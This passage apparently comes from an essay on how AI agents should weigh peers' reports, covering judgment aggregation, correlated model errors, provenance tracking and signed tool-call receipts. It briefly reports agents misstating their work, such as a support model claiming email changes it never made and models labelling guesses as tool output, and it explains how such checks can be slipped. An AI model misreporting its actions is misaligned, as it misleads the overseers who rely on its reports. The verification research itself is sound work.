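Fermé and Hansson's requirement that the accepted part follow from the whole prevents this mistake, because a finding about ten records in a sample of 500 doesn't imply that exactly two per cent of all records lack consent. The requirement also stops a receiver from dropping a hedge or a condition. Neither "The records will probably be gone by Friday" nor "The records will be gone by Friday if the scan is finished" implies "The records will be gone by Friday".

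But a receiver can satisfy this requirement and still lose the evidence for a claim. "Two per cent of the sampled records lack consent" follows from the audit message, but it would also be true if the auditor had found one missing consent in a sample of 50 instead of ten in 500. With random sampling, one in 50 is compatible with a true share of anything from nearly zero to over ten per cent, a much wider range than ten in 500 allows. A receiver who has lost the sample size can't tell which result the auditor found.

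Other links in the message are easier to miss. The commitment field reads "the data team will delete them by Friday", but only the issue field shows what "them" refers to. The release on Monday presumably depends on the deletion, but the auditor wrote the two in separate fields without connecting them. If the knowledge-base agent stored the release date without the promise, anyone who looked it up would see what looked like an unconditional plan.

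Doubts spread along the same links. If an access log shows that the auditor opened only 50 records, the log contradicts the perspective field and removes much of the support for the issue field, but it is not evidence that the true share differs from two per cent. Similarly, if the data team misses its Friday deadline, Monday's release is in doubt.

A receiver can check for such links by reading each field alone. If the field then makes a stronger claim than the sender did, or no longer shows a reason to doubt it, the receiver should keep the missing words with it. Xu offers a partial safeguard because the pointer in a rewritten entry leads back to the original message, which no agent can alter. A later reader could then recover the sample size if some agent still had the original. The sender can prevent the problem more reliably by writing "ten of 500 sampled records lack consent" in a single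 field.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

A receiver that hears from several peers can also divide their messages by field and accept what most of them report for each one. Suppose three agents have reviewed an experiment. They all agree that the team should accept the result if and only if the test was valid and the result was significant.

| | Test valid? | Result significant? | Accept the result? |
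| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Peer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Peer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers break the rule even though each peer's answers follow it. A receiver that stored the bottom row would believe that the test was valid and the result significant, that the team should accept any significant result from a valid test, and that the team should not accept this one.

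List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. Majorities can even accept all the premises for a conclusion that nobody holds. In List and Pettit's example, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They think it worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the cost is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, although a majority accepts each condition.

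Replacing majority voting with another rule of the same general kind doesn't help. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments, including everything that follows from them, while meeting all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgments;
- it treats all the individuals equally; and
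- it treats all the propositions alike, and settles each one using only the individuals' judgments about that proposition.

The same difficulty affects numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion, but €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also produces a mismatch. Dietrich and List, who mention combining the inputs of AI agents as one application, prove a similar impossibility result for any problem in which three or more issues jointly constrain one another.

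They consider the requirement to settle each issue separately one of the more contestable conditions. The experts' views on productivity and employment are plainly relevant to total output, so ignoring them when estimating it is odd. But dropping the requirement lets some individuals change the group's answer on one issue by misreporting their view on another. This matters little among peers that report honestly, but a receiver with a possible deceiver among its peers has to weigh the risk of manipulation against the risk of contradiction.

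The simplest way for the receiver to stay consistent is to vote on only some of the questions. It can take the majority view on validity and significance and work out the conclusion, which in this case means accepting the result. Or it can take the majority view on the conclusion alone, which means not accepting it. To compare the two methods, suppose that each of the three peers judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The methods would then reach the right conclusion this often:

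| What is actually the case | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test is valid and the result significant | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of these is true | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither is true | 98.9% | 99.5% |

A team accepts more of the results it should accept if it votes on the premises, but slightly fewer of those it should reject if it votes on the conclusion. A team that would suffer badly from accepting a false result might prefer to vote on the conclusion, although it would then have no agreed reason for its decision.

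A cautious receiver could also believe only what a large majority reports. List and Pettit cite a theorem that guarantees consistency for three propositions if the required majority is more than two-thirds. With three peers that means unanimity, so the receiver in the example would reach no conclusions. Dietrich and List discuss another option, which is to adopt the consistent set of answers closest overall to the peers' reports. If closeness means the fewest disagreements, this doesn't settle the example either, because the three peers' sets of answers tie.

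Systems that combine reports from language models face much the same choice. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models searched for faulty steps in written reasoning. Majority voting found only 38–63% of the faults, because the models seldom picked exactly the same step. Keeping every fault that any model reported worked far better, and in two of the six panels it outperformed deliberation among the models. But the claims it kept might repeat or contradict one another, whereas deliberation combined claims into a single verdict. The benchmark scored only which steps the models identified, so it can't show whether deliberation made their explanations more consistent.

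When peers have different expertise, the receiver may not need a vote. It could believe a statistician about significance and a laboratory specialist about validity, then apply the rule itself. Similarly, Hunter's patient believes a doctor only about the illness and a jeweller only about the diamond. This method gives no answer when two sources trusted on the same topic contradict each other, so Hunter adds degrees of trust, and the patient believes the more trusted source.

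### Where to divide a message

A receiver can soundly accept part of a message if it divides the message into complete claims and judges each claim by the sender's competence on its topic. The audit message contains three main claims, which don't correspond to its five fields.

| Claim | Fields it needs | What the receiver needs to know about the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a sample of 500 records from version 3, two per cent lack consent | focus, issue, perspective | whether it counts missing consents accurately |
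| The data team has promised to delete the faulty records by Friday | focus, issue, commitment | whether it passes on promises accurately |
| The company intends to release the product on Monday, presumably after the deletion | focus, issue, commitment, intent | whether it has seen the current release plan |

Several fields appear in more than one row, so rejecting a claim doesn't always mean deleting its fields. The compliance agent can doubt that the data team made any promise and still need the issue field for the first claim. It has checked the auditor's counts before, so it can believe the first claim while storing the other two as the auditor's reports.

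If the compliance agent later learns that the data team promised nothing, it should find out what went wrong before deciding whether to keep believing the count. A misread calendar entry would be no reason to doubt the count, but if the auditor invented the promise, it might have invented the count as well. A receiver can still use role weights to choose which claims to store, as long as it keeps or drops each claim whole.

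## What makes a check independent?

The compliance agent trusts the audit agent's counts because its own recounts have matched them. Those matches are good evidence only if a recount would probably have differed from the audit agent's count when that count was wrong. So a check is independent to the degree that it would not fail when the peer does.

Suppose a peer and a checker each judge true-or-false claims correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988.

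Now suppose that the checker repeats 60% of the peer's errors. Both are wrong in 6% of cases, only the peer in 4%, and only the checker in 4%, so both are right in the remaining 86%. A claim they agree on is right with probability 0.86 / 0.92, or about 0.935. The checker is as accurate as before, but its agreement reduces the chance of error much less.

| Share of the peer's errors that the checker repeats | How often the two agree | Chance that an agreed claim is right |
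| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 1.000 |
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 0.988 |
| 30% | 86% | 0.965 |
| 60% | 92% | 0.935 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.900 |

The more errors an auditor and a checker share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence. An operator who picked a checker because it seldom disagreed with the auditor could easily end up with a useless one.

### Copied opinions

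Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between rival experts, and warns against simply counting how many people are on each side. A guru's devoted followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

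His argument uses Bayes' rule. When a second speaker agrees with a first,

new odds = old odds × P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

A blind follower agrees with certainty in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't move. The ratio is also 1 for someone who follows the first speaker 40% of the time, whether that speaker is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In the example above, the independent checker's ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which raises the odds from 9 to 81. For the checker that repeats 60% of the peer's errors, the ratio is about 0.956 / 0.6 = 1.6, which raises the odds from 9 to only about 14.

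Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add to the first. The second speaker may have reached it by a separate route, as another eyewitness would, or may have checked the first speaker's reasons for problems and found none.

He also points out that if every opinion deserves some belief by default, the number of people who hold it seems to matter a great deal. This is awkward for anti-reductionists. They can say that evidence of copying is a defeater, since it removes the extra support that a copied report seemed to give. But a receiver that can't tell who copied whom has no such evidence, and might count twenty copies as twenty independent reports.

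David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. (This is not the C. A. J. Coady who accused global reductionists of arguing in a circle.) Lackey raised a further objection in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains with a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement adds support if he first checked the answer or considered whether Beth was any good at logic. If he copied blindly, she argues, his opinion counts for little because he was being irrational. Either way, she sees no need for a special principle about dependent opinions.

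Barnett thinks the principle holds if dependence is defined in terms of prediction. For him, one opinion depends completely on another if somebody could have been certain in advance that the second would follow from the first. He imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. These people are rational and reliable, and may never have met. But if they all judge a chicken to be male, the chance that they are right is still only 90%, because anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted the rest.

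This case matters most for software. Two copies of one model may be no more independent than two people watching the same strut, even if the copies never exchange a message. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) similarly distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and compares ten identical experts who decide separately to one person checking the same evidence ten times.

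A check can still be useful when the agents have been in contact. Barnett considers a case in which Chad copies Beth's answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. If a checker did this for a peer that is right 90% of the time, and never changed a correct answer, a claim it left unchanged would be right with probability 0.90 / 0.95, or 0.947. That is higher than the 0.935 for the checker that worked alone but shared 60% of the peer's errors. Agents with complementary skills can do even better. If they never make the same mistake, as in the top row of the table, they are always right when they agree.

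As Barnett recognises, an answer can be impossible to predict with certainty and still not be an independent check. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, and writes the opposite if he does. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, yet it adds nothing to hers. Goldman's ratio gives the right result here, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. The ratio is therefore a more useful test for a receiver than predictability.

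### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models in a second collection, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and similar designs. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

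In this study, two models gave the same answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, whereas in the worked example the checker repeats 60% of all the peer's errors. If a checker fails on half of the questions that the peer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 30% of the peer's errors.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

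Later studies found even more overlap on particular subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

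*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too. GPT-4o is an old model, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, the errors of better models will overlap more.

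It seems natural to choose a checker from a different model family, but this may help less than it should. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. They use the formula

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. (If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and one repeats 60% of the other's errors, ρ is about 0.56.) In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their written answers, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% of false claims together, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

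The formula shows that a more accurate checker from the peer's own family can be better than a less accurate one from another family. If a peer is wrong 10% of the time, a checker from another family that is also wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.26, will share its error on 3.3% of claims. A checker from the same family that is wrong only 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, will share it on 2.9%.

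Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without them by giving two models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method can't distinguish them from two models that are right. It therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, and it detects fewer of them when the models are more consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

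### One model as author and reviewer

The overlap should be greatest when one model does both jobs. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, which checks research claims against published papers. One model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, plays three roles: an advocate looks for support, a skeptic looks for objections, and an arbitrator decides whether each claim is supported, contested, refuted or unknown. The advocate and the skeptic don't see each other's output. Eze calls debate between copies of one model "self-critique with theatrics", and gave the roles opposing instructions to reduce the problem.

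Giving the advocate and the skeptic different instructions changed what they wrote. The similarity between their claims was 0.852, compared with 0.918 in a debate where both sides had the same instructions, and the share of contested claims rose from 15.4% to 22.0%. But a single critic contested 20.1% without any debate. The software also told both roles to avoid each other's points and made them try again whenever the similarity exceeded 0.85, which partly explains the lower similarity.

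A bigger problem is that different claims can rest on the same error, as when an advocate and a skeptic argue opposite sides from the same misreading of a paper. Eze had no set of correct verdicts to compare the results with, so the experiment can't show how often the roles went wrong together. It also didn't include panels of different models.

VerifyAgent's most independent check comes from outside the model. Each supported claim must include a short excerpt from a paper, and a separate classifier tests whether the excerpt backs the claim. In Eze's audit, 21.7% of VerifyAgent's supported claims were still unfounded, even though they had survived the debate. The rate for the single critic was 25.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

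Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, treats agreement between models as a possible guide to further checking and wants the final check to use a source outside the models. Marinov mentions a research system whose developers list as a limitation that its author and reviewer use the same model, but also cites evidence that repeated checks by one model can improve results. That is plausible, because writing and checking are different tasks. A model that makes a mistake in the middle of a long calculation may well get the same line right when it sees that line alone.

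If the audit agent and the compliance agent run the same model, the compliance agent gains little by rereading the audit agent's reasoning, even if it is told to be stricter. It should use a check that can fail in a different way, such as opening the file and counting.

### Tracing a claim's ancestry

Copying between agents is easier to detect than a shared blind spot, because software can record it. In Xu's Mesh Memory Protocol, each message has a key computed from its content. When an agent rewrites a peer's message, the new entry lists the original's key as its parent. An entry's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. Each agent also keeps a list of the keys it has produced, and an incoming message is an echo if

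ancestors of the message ∩ receiver's own keys ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one key is on both lists.

Suppose the audit agent sends its finding under the key A1. The knowledge-base agent rewrites it as K1, with A1 as the parent. A planning agent reads K1 and tells the audit agent in message P1 that one record in fifty has no consent form. The wording is new, but P1's ancestors are K1 and A1. The audit agent recognises A1 as its own, so it knows that P1 doesn't confirm its count.

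If the compliance agent receives both A1 and P1, the echo rule won't help it, since it wrote none of these messages. But it can compare the ancestry of A1 and P1 and find that P1 descends from A1, so it has heard from only one auditor. Xu lists cross-checking between separate lines of descent as future work.

Common ancestry shows that two reports are connected, but it doesn't make the later one worthless. A second auditor might read A1, then draw its own sample and count again. Its message could list A1 as an ancestor and still be strong evidence, like the opinion of Goldman's listener who tests the first speaker's reasons. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of this debate, gives the example of two experts who separately draw on the same new book. The second expert still adds support, because each has judged the book with their own expertise.

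Separate ancestry is even weaker evidence of independence. Two agents that read the same faulty web page or run the same script will send messages with no common ancestor, just as Barnett's chicken-sexers may have learned their method separately. An agent that copied a claim and sent it as a fresh observation would list no parents.

The records can also be wrong. In the message that Xu captured in April 2026, a bug had given the receiver's entry the same key as the sender's original, so the entry appeared to be its own parent. Xu has since fixed this. He also notes that messages don't yet carry their own signatures, so a receiver has to rely on the connection to identify the author.

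### A dispute settled by rereading the plan

Xu describes a dispute that arose while three copies of Claude Opus 4.7 were producing training stories. Before the work began, a written plan had fixed how the team would validate its model settings. Partway through, the agent doing the work proposed a different method, and the quality reviewer accepted it on the grounds that it was standard practice. The compliance agent used its power to halt the work, citing the plan. Without any human stepping in, the reviewer then reread the plan and changed its mind, and the first agent agreed and rebuilt its work to comply.

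Xu presents this as a success for tracing claims to their source. It also shows that copies of one model can disagree when they have different roles and memories. But the reviewer at first approved the change, and a majority vote at that point would have let it through. The independent check came from the document, whose text did not depend on what the three agents believed and so could contradict two of them.

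The plan was such a good check because the dispute was about what the team had agreed, and the plan was the agreement itself. Reading it was closer to observation than to hearing testimony. It couldn't have settled whether the new method was statistically better than the old one. For the claim that two per cent of records lack consent, the equivalent of the plan is the dataset, and the auditor's message is only a report about it. Since all three agents used the same model to read the plan, they might have misread an ambiguous plan in the same way.

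### Receipts for tool calls

A receiver often can't reread the original source, but it may be able to check a record of what the sender did. Basu (2026) proposes a system for this, NabaOS, in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. It sorts an agent's claims by how the agent knows them, using categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy whose theory of knowledge dates from around the second century. Nyāya recognises perception, inference, comparison and reliable testimony as sources of knowledge. Basu adds absence, which a later Indian thinker had proposed, and a category for claims with no evidence.

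The table applies this scheme to the audit agent. The last three claims are invented, since its message contains nothing of those kinds.

| How the agent knows | Claim | What the software checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| perception (direct tool output) | ten of the 500 sampled records lack consent | whether a tool returned that count |
| inference | two per cent of the whole dataset lacks consent | whether the facts behind the inference are on record |
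| testimony | the data team will delete the faulty records by Friday | whether the agent opened the source it cites |
| absence | no customer has complained | whether the search came back empty |
| comparison | this dataset is cleaner than version 2 | whether the comparison is valid |
| no evidence | the data team works hard | nothing; the software flags the claim |

This approach divides a message by the evidence for each part, whereas Xu's role weights divide it by the receiver's job. A role weight applies to the issue field as a whole, but that field contains both the auditor's count of the sample and its inference to the whole dataset, which need different checks.

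The checks rely on receipts. When the model asks to use a tool, the program that runs the agent makes the call and writes a receipt with the tool's name, coded summaries of the input and output, the number of results, some key facts and the time. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model then writes its answer, labels each claim with its source and cites the receipt. The software looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the record. If the model cites a call that never happened, the software finds no receipt. This would catch a support agent like Ministral 8B, which reported changing email addresses when it had not.

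Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of misreported facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). These rates average about 87%, although Basu gives the overall figure as 91%. The system raised false alarms in 4% of the scenarios without errors, and a check took less than 15 milliseconds. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so detection rates could be lower in practice.

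Some of the checks depend on the model's honesty. A model that labels its guesses as tool output may get them past the inference check, and even cooperative models left out the labels in 8–15% of responses. The software treats unlabelled responses as having no evidence. The receipt format that Basu prints also has a gap, because the signature covers the output but not the separate entries for the number of results and the key facts. A careful checker would recompute those from the output.

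Basu designed the receipts for a person using their own agent. Between peers, they are harder to check independently because the same key both signs and checks them. If the compliance agent had the key to check the auditor's receipts, it could also forge them. The alternative is to ask the operator of the auditor's software to check them and take the operator's word for the result.

A receipt is an independent check on whether the auditor reported its tool's output correctly, because the model's mistakes don't affect what the other program records. But it doesn't check whether the output itself is right. Responses that NabaOS marked as fully verified were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from tools that returned wrong data. If the audit script misses consent forms stored in an old format, the receipt will record the wrong count. To catch that error, the compliance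 agent would have to open version 3 and count with a script that handles the old forms, which takes more work than looking up a receipt.

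## When a check is worth its cost, for one agent and for a group

Whether a fresh count is worth the work depends on what the compliance agent stands to lose by taking the auditor's word.

Suppose that a check always gives the right answer and costs 5, and that acting on a false field would cost 20. If p is the probability that the field is true, accepting it unchecked carries an expected loss of

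(1 − p) × 20.

A perfect check removes that loss, so the receiver should check when (1 − p) × 20 is more than 5, that is, when p is below 0.75.

The sometimes careless peer gets each field right with probability 0.88, so the expected loss from accepting a field unchecked is 0.12 × 20 = 2.4, and the receiver should accept it. If another field in the message has proved wrong, the probability that this one is right drops to about 0.72 and the expected loss rises to about 5.7, which makes the same check worthwhile.

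The size of the loss matters as much as the probability of error. Suppose a check costs 5. If accepting a false field would lose the receiver 200, it should check any field less than 97.5% likely to be true. If the loss would be only 4, checking is never worthwhile. An agent following this rule might accept a newcomer's word when little is at stake and recheck a proven colleague when much is. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its theory of testimony.

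The rule needs a value for p, so it doesn't settle the philosophers' dispute. The knowledge-base agent has no record of the auditor from which to estimate p. An anti-reductionist could start p above 0.75 because the auditor asserted the claim and nothing counts against it, whereas a reductionist would ask what supports that number. The rule also concerns only what to do, so it is the same whether or not the stakes affect what a receiver is justified in believing.

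### Results that could not change the decision

A receiver can also drop a field. Suppose dropping a true field causes a loss of 10, perhaps because it delays the release. Accepting the field then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 20, and dropping it has an expected loss of p × 10. Without a check, the receiver should therefore accept the field when p is above two-thirds and drop it when p is below two-thirds.

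A check has value only if some result would change whether the receiver accepts the field. A poor checker might object to 30% of false fields and 15% of true ones. If the probability p that a field is true starts at 0.88, an objection lowers it to about 0.79. The receiver would be less confident but would still accept the field, as it would have without the checker, so this check isn't worth any effort.

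A good but fallible checker is worth less than a perfect one. At a probability of 0.72, an independent checker that is right 90% of the time cuts the expected loss from 5.7 to about 1.3. It is worth up to 4.4, so the receiver should not pay 5 for it. A checker that shares the peer's blind spots might endorse 60% of the false fields and object to only 4% of the true ones. It would cut the loss to 3.7, so it is worth about 2, less than half as much as the independent checker.

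### A benchmark with known best answers

Chu and Huang tested whether language models make such choices well. Besides the pairs of histories described earlier, their benchmark contains 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner. The prompt gives the probabilities and the costs, so a program can calculate the best action at each decision.

In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs, the first and last in domain X and the second in domain Y. In each domain, the partner is in a good state with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a bad one. The partner succeeds 90% of the time in a good state and 30% in a bad one. For each job, the model can delegate for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that guarantees the job but gives no information about the partner. After the first job, there is a 0.4 probability that a software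 change redraws the partner's state in X, in which case good and bad are equally likely. A failure on the last job costs 12, and its backup costs 3.5.

The program starts from the last job and works backwards.

- If the partner succeeded at the first job, the probability of a good state in X rises to 0.875, and the software change brings it down to 0.725. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, so the model should delegate.
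- If the partner failed, the probability falls to 0.25 and the change brings it up to 0.35. Delegating would now lose 5.88 on average, so the model should buy the backup.
- If the model bought the backup for the first job, it learned nothing about the partner. Delegating the last job would lose 3.94 on average, so it should buy the backup again.

Seeing the first result therefore saves about 0.23 on the last job, on average. Delegation is also cheaper than the backup for the first job itself, and over all three jobs the expected cost is 6.63 if the model begins by delegating and 7.54 if it begins with the backup. In general,

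expected cost of an action = its immediate expected cost + the average, over the possible feedback, of the lowest expected cost from then on.

Chu and Huang's program applied this to 10,652 decision points. In 74 of the scenarios, the first decision was whether to pay to test one of two contributors before a possible change to one of them. Testing was worth the money in 42 of these scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32.

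| Model | All three decisions best (324 scenarios) | Needless tests (of 32) | Needless tests with no value at all | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
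| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Six of the seven models bought needless tests, 108 in all. Sixty-one of these would have been worthless even if free, because they could not reduce the expected cost of the later decisions. All but one of the 108 were on the contributor that was going to stay the same, where a result would at least remain valid, so the models weren't choosing their tests at random. But they paid too much for them. In one scenario, for example, six models spent 0.30 on a test that would save only 0.046.

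The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect formatting, because an unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as a mistake. Each model went through each scenario only once. In a second version of 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang told each model, after every result, exactly how likely the partner was to be in each state. This corrected six of Haiku's decisions but made five others wrong, so knowing how reliable a partner is doesn't guarantee a sensible choice about checking.

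An agent can also learn about a partner without a separate test, by dividing the work so that the results are informative. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes of two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, while reserving both routes showed only whether at least one had worked. Although relying on one adviser had the higher immediate cost, it lowered the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68.

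In all 15 scenarios like this, the informative choice cost slightly more at first. Sol made that choice in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Yet Sonnet bought the information in all seven matching scenarios that offered it as an explicit audit. It bought checks that were labelled as such, but usually passed up ordinary work that could serve as a check. The compliance agent has a similar opportunity on Friday. If the data team searches the whole dataset itself, the number of records it deletes will be good evidence about the auditor's figure of two per cent, without extra work.

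### One rule for a whole community

Each agent's policy affects what the others hear, so a rule that works well for one agent may work badly when everyone follows it. *Reliability of testimonial norms in scientific communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) compares several rules by assigning each in turn to every scientist in a simulated network.

In the running example, each scientist studies one of several pills and tries to find out whether it does more good than harm. Given enough patients, she settles on the right answer about her own pill. Neighbours in the network can share data if they study the same pill, but only yes-or-no opinions if they study different ones, so each scientist depends on testimony for every pill but her own. Mayo-Wilson considers six rules for using that testimony.

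| Rule | Whose opinion a scientist adopts about another pill | Does everyone end up right if nobody mishears? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reidian | a random neighbour's | yes |
| majoritarian Reidian | the majority of her neighbours' | not always |
| expert-truster | a random expert neighbour's, or any neighbour's if none is an expert | yes |
| majoritarian expert-truster | the majority of her expert neighbours', or of all her neighbours' if none is an expert | not always |
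| proximitist | that of the neighbour with the shortest path to an expert | yes |
| majoritarian proximitist | the majority of the neighbours with the shortest path to an expert | yes |

The Reidian rule is cruder than Reid's own view, because it has no place for defeaters, and Mayo-Wilson knows of no philosopher who holds it. It still does surprisingly well. As long as some path links every pair of scientists, a true opinion eventually spreads from the experts to everybody else, and once everyone shares it, nobody has a false opinion left to pass on. Majority rules can fail because a close-knit group with the same false belief will keep finding itself in the majority. (Conformity isn't always harmful, however. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that in some contexts it makes people more reliable.)

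Mayo-Wilson also measured how quickly communities reached the truth in about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 scientists. The four rules that always succeed were equally fast, except that Reidians were slower on easy questions. On hard questions, the experts take so long to find the answer that the time needed to spread it hardly matters. For example, people tried to fly for millennia, but knowledge of how to build planes spread around the world within a few years of the first ones.

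The ranking changes when scientists sometimes mishear each other. If there is a fixed chance of mistaking a yes for a no, and scientists remember only a limited number of past reports, no rule can guarantee that everyone ends up right for good, so it is more useful to compare the share of beliefs that remain false in the long run. Reidians had the highest error rate, followed by expert-trusters, proximitists and majoritarian proximitists. In this model, looking for reasons to prefer one speaker to another reduces error only because scientists mishear each other.

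An expert's answer becomes less reliable the more times it is retold. If each retelling has a 5% chance of reversing a yes-or-no answer, the answer is right 95% of the time after one retelling, about 86% after three and about 80% after five. In an insular community, where scientists mostly talk to others in their specialty, experts pool more data and make discoveries sooner. But their findings pass through more people to reach other specialties, so they pick up more errors. The error rate rose quickly with insularity among Reidians and expert-trusters, and much more slowly among both kinds of proximitist.

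Software can copy a message perfectly, but agents on Xu's protocol rewrite each message before storing it, which introduces errors like those people make when they mishear. The protocol's pointers would let a receiver count how many times a claim has been rewritten since its source and prefer the version with the fewest rewrites, much as a proximitist would.

The model also favors trusting agents by assuming that nobody lies and that every expert eventually gets the answer right. It covers only what to believe when told something, and leaves out whom to ask and when to stop looking.

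### When a community stops looking

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists learning from one another's experiments and found that, in some contexts, a community reaches the truth more reliably when its members know less about their colleagues' results. The more reliable communities also tended to be slower.

The problem resembles a choice between two coins. The scientists want to know which lands heads more often, but each can flip only one per round, so they flip the one that currently looks better. If the better coin has an unlucky start and everybody hears about it, they may all switch to the worse coin and never collect the results that would correct them. Each scientist chooses sensibly for that round, but the group loses evidence it needs. In a sparser network, some scientists miss the bad news and keep flipping the better coin.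 Assaad notes in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* that later researchers questioned how far the finding extends.

Alice Huang (not the Huang who worked on the reliance benchmark) shows in *Track Records* that a group can go wrong even if nobody stops experimenting. Her simulated scientists estimate how often one coin lands heads. Each tosses it once per round and combines the result with the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted best so far. They can all see one another's complete, accurate records. Yet the group ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored testimony, and the scientists consulted most were less reliably the most accurate.

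Early records were misleading because a good one was often luck. The lucky scientists' opinions spread, and then everyone predicted so similarly that the scientists could no longer use the records to tell good judges from bad. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, but only a little when half of them chose informants at random. This result is awkward for a local reductionist, because a short record is a positive reason to trust a speaker, but a community that acts on short records may be worse off than one that waits.

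Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, reach a more hopeful result. They built 376 agents, each a copy of a real person who had judged how probable 1,200 general-knowledge claims were. Every agent starts with an urn holding one ticket for each agent, itself included. A round goes like this:

1. The agent picks a claim at random and draws a ticket to decide whom to consult.
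2. It learns whether the claim is true.
3. It compares its own answer with the informant's and adds a ticket for whichever was closer to the truth.

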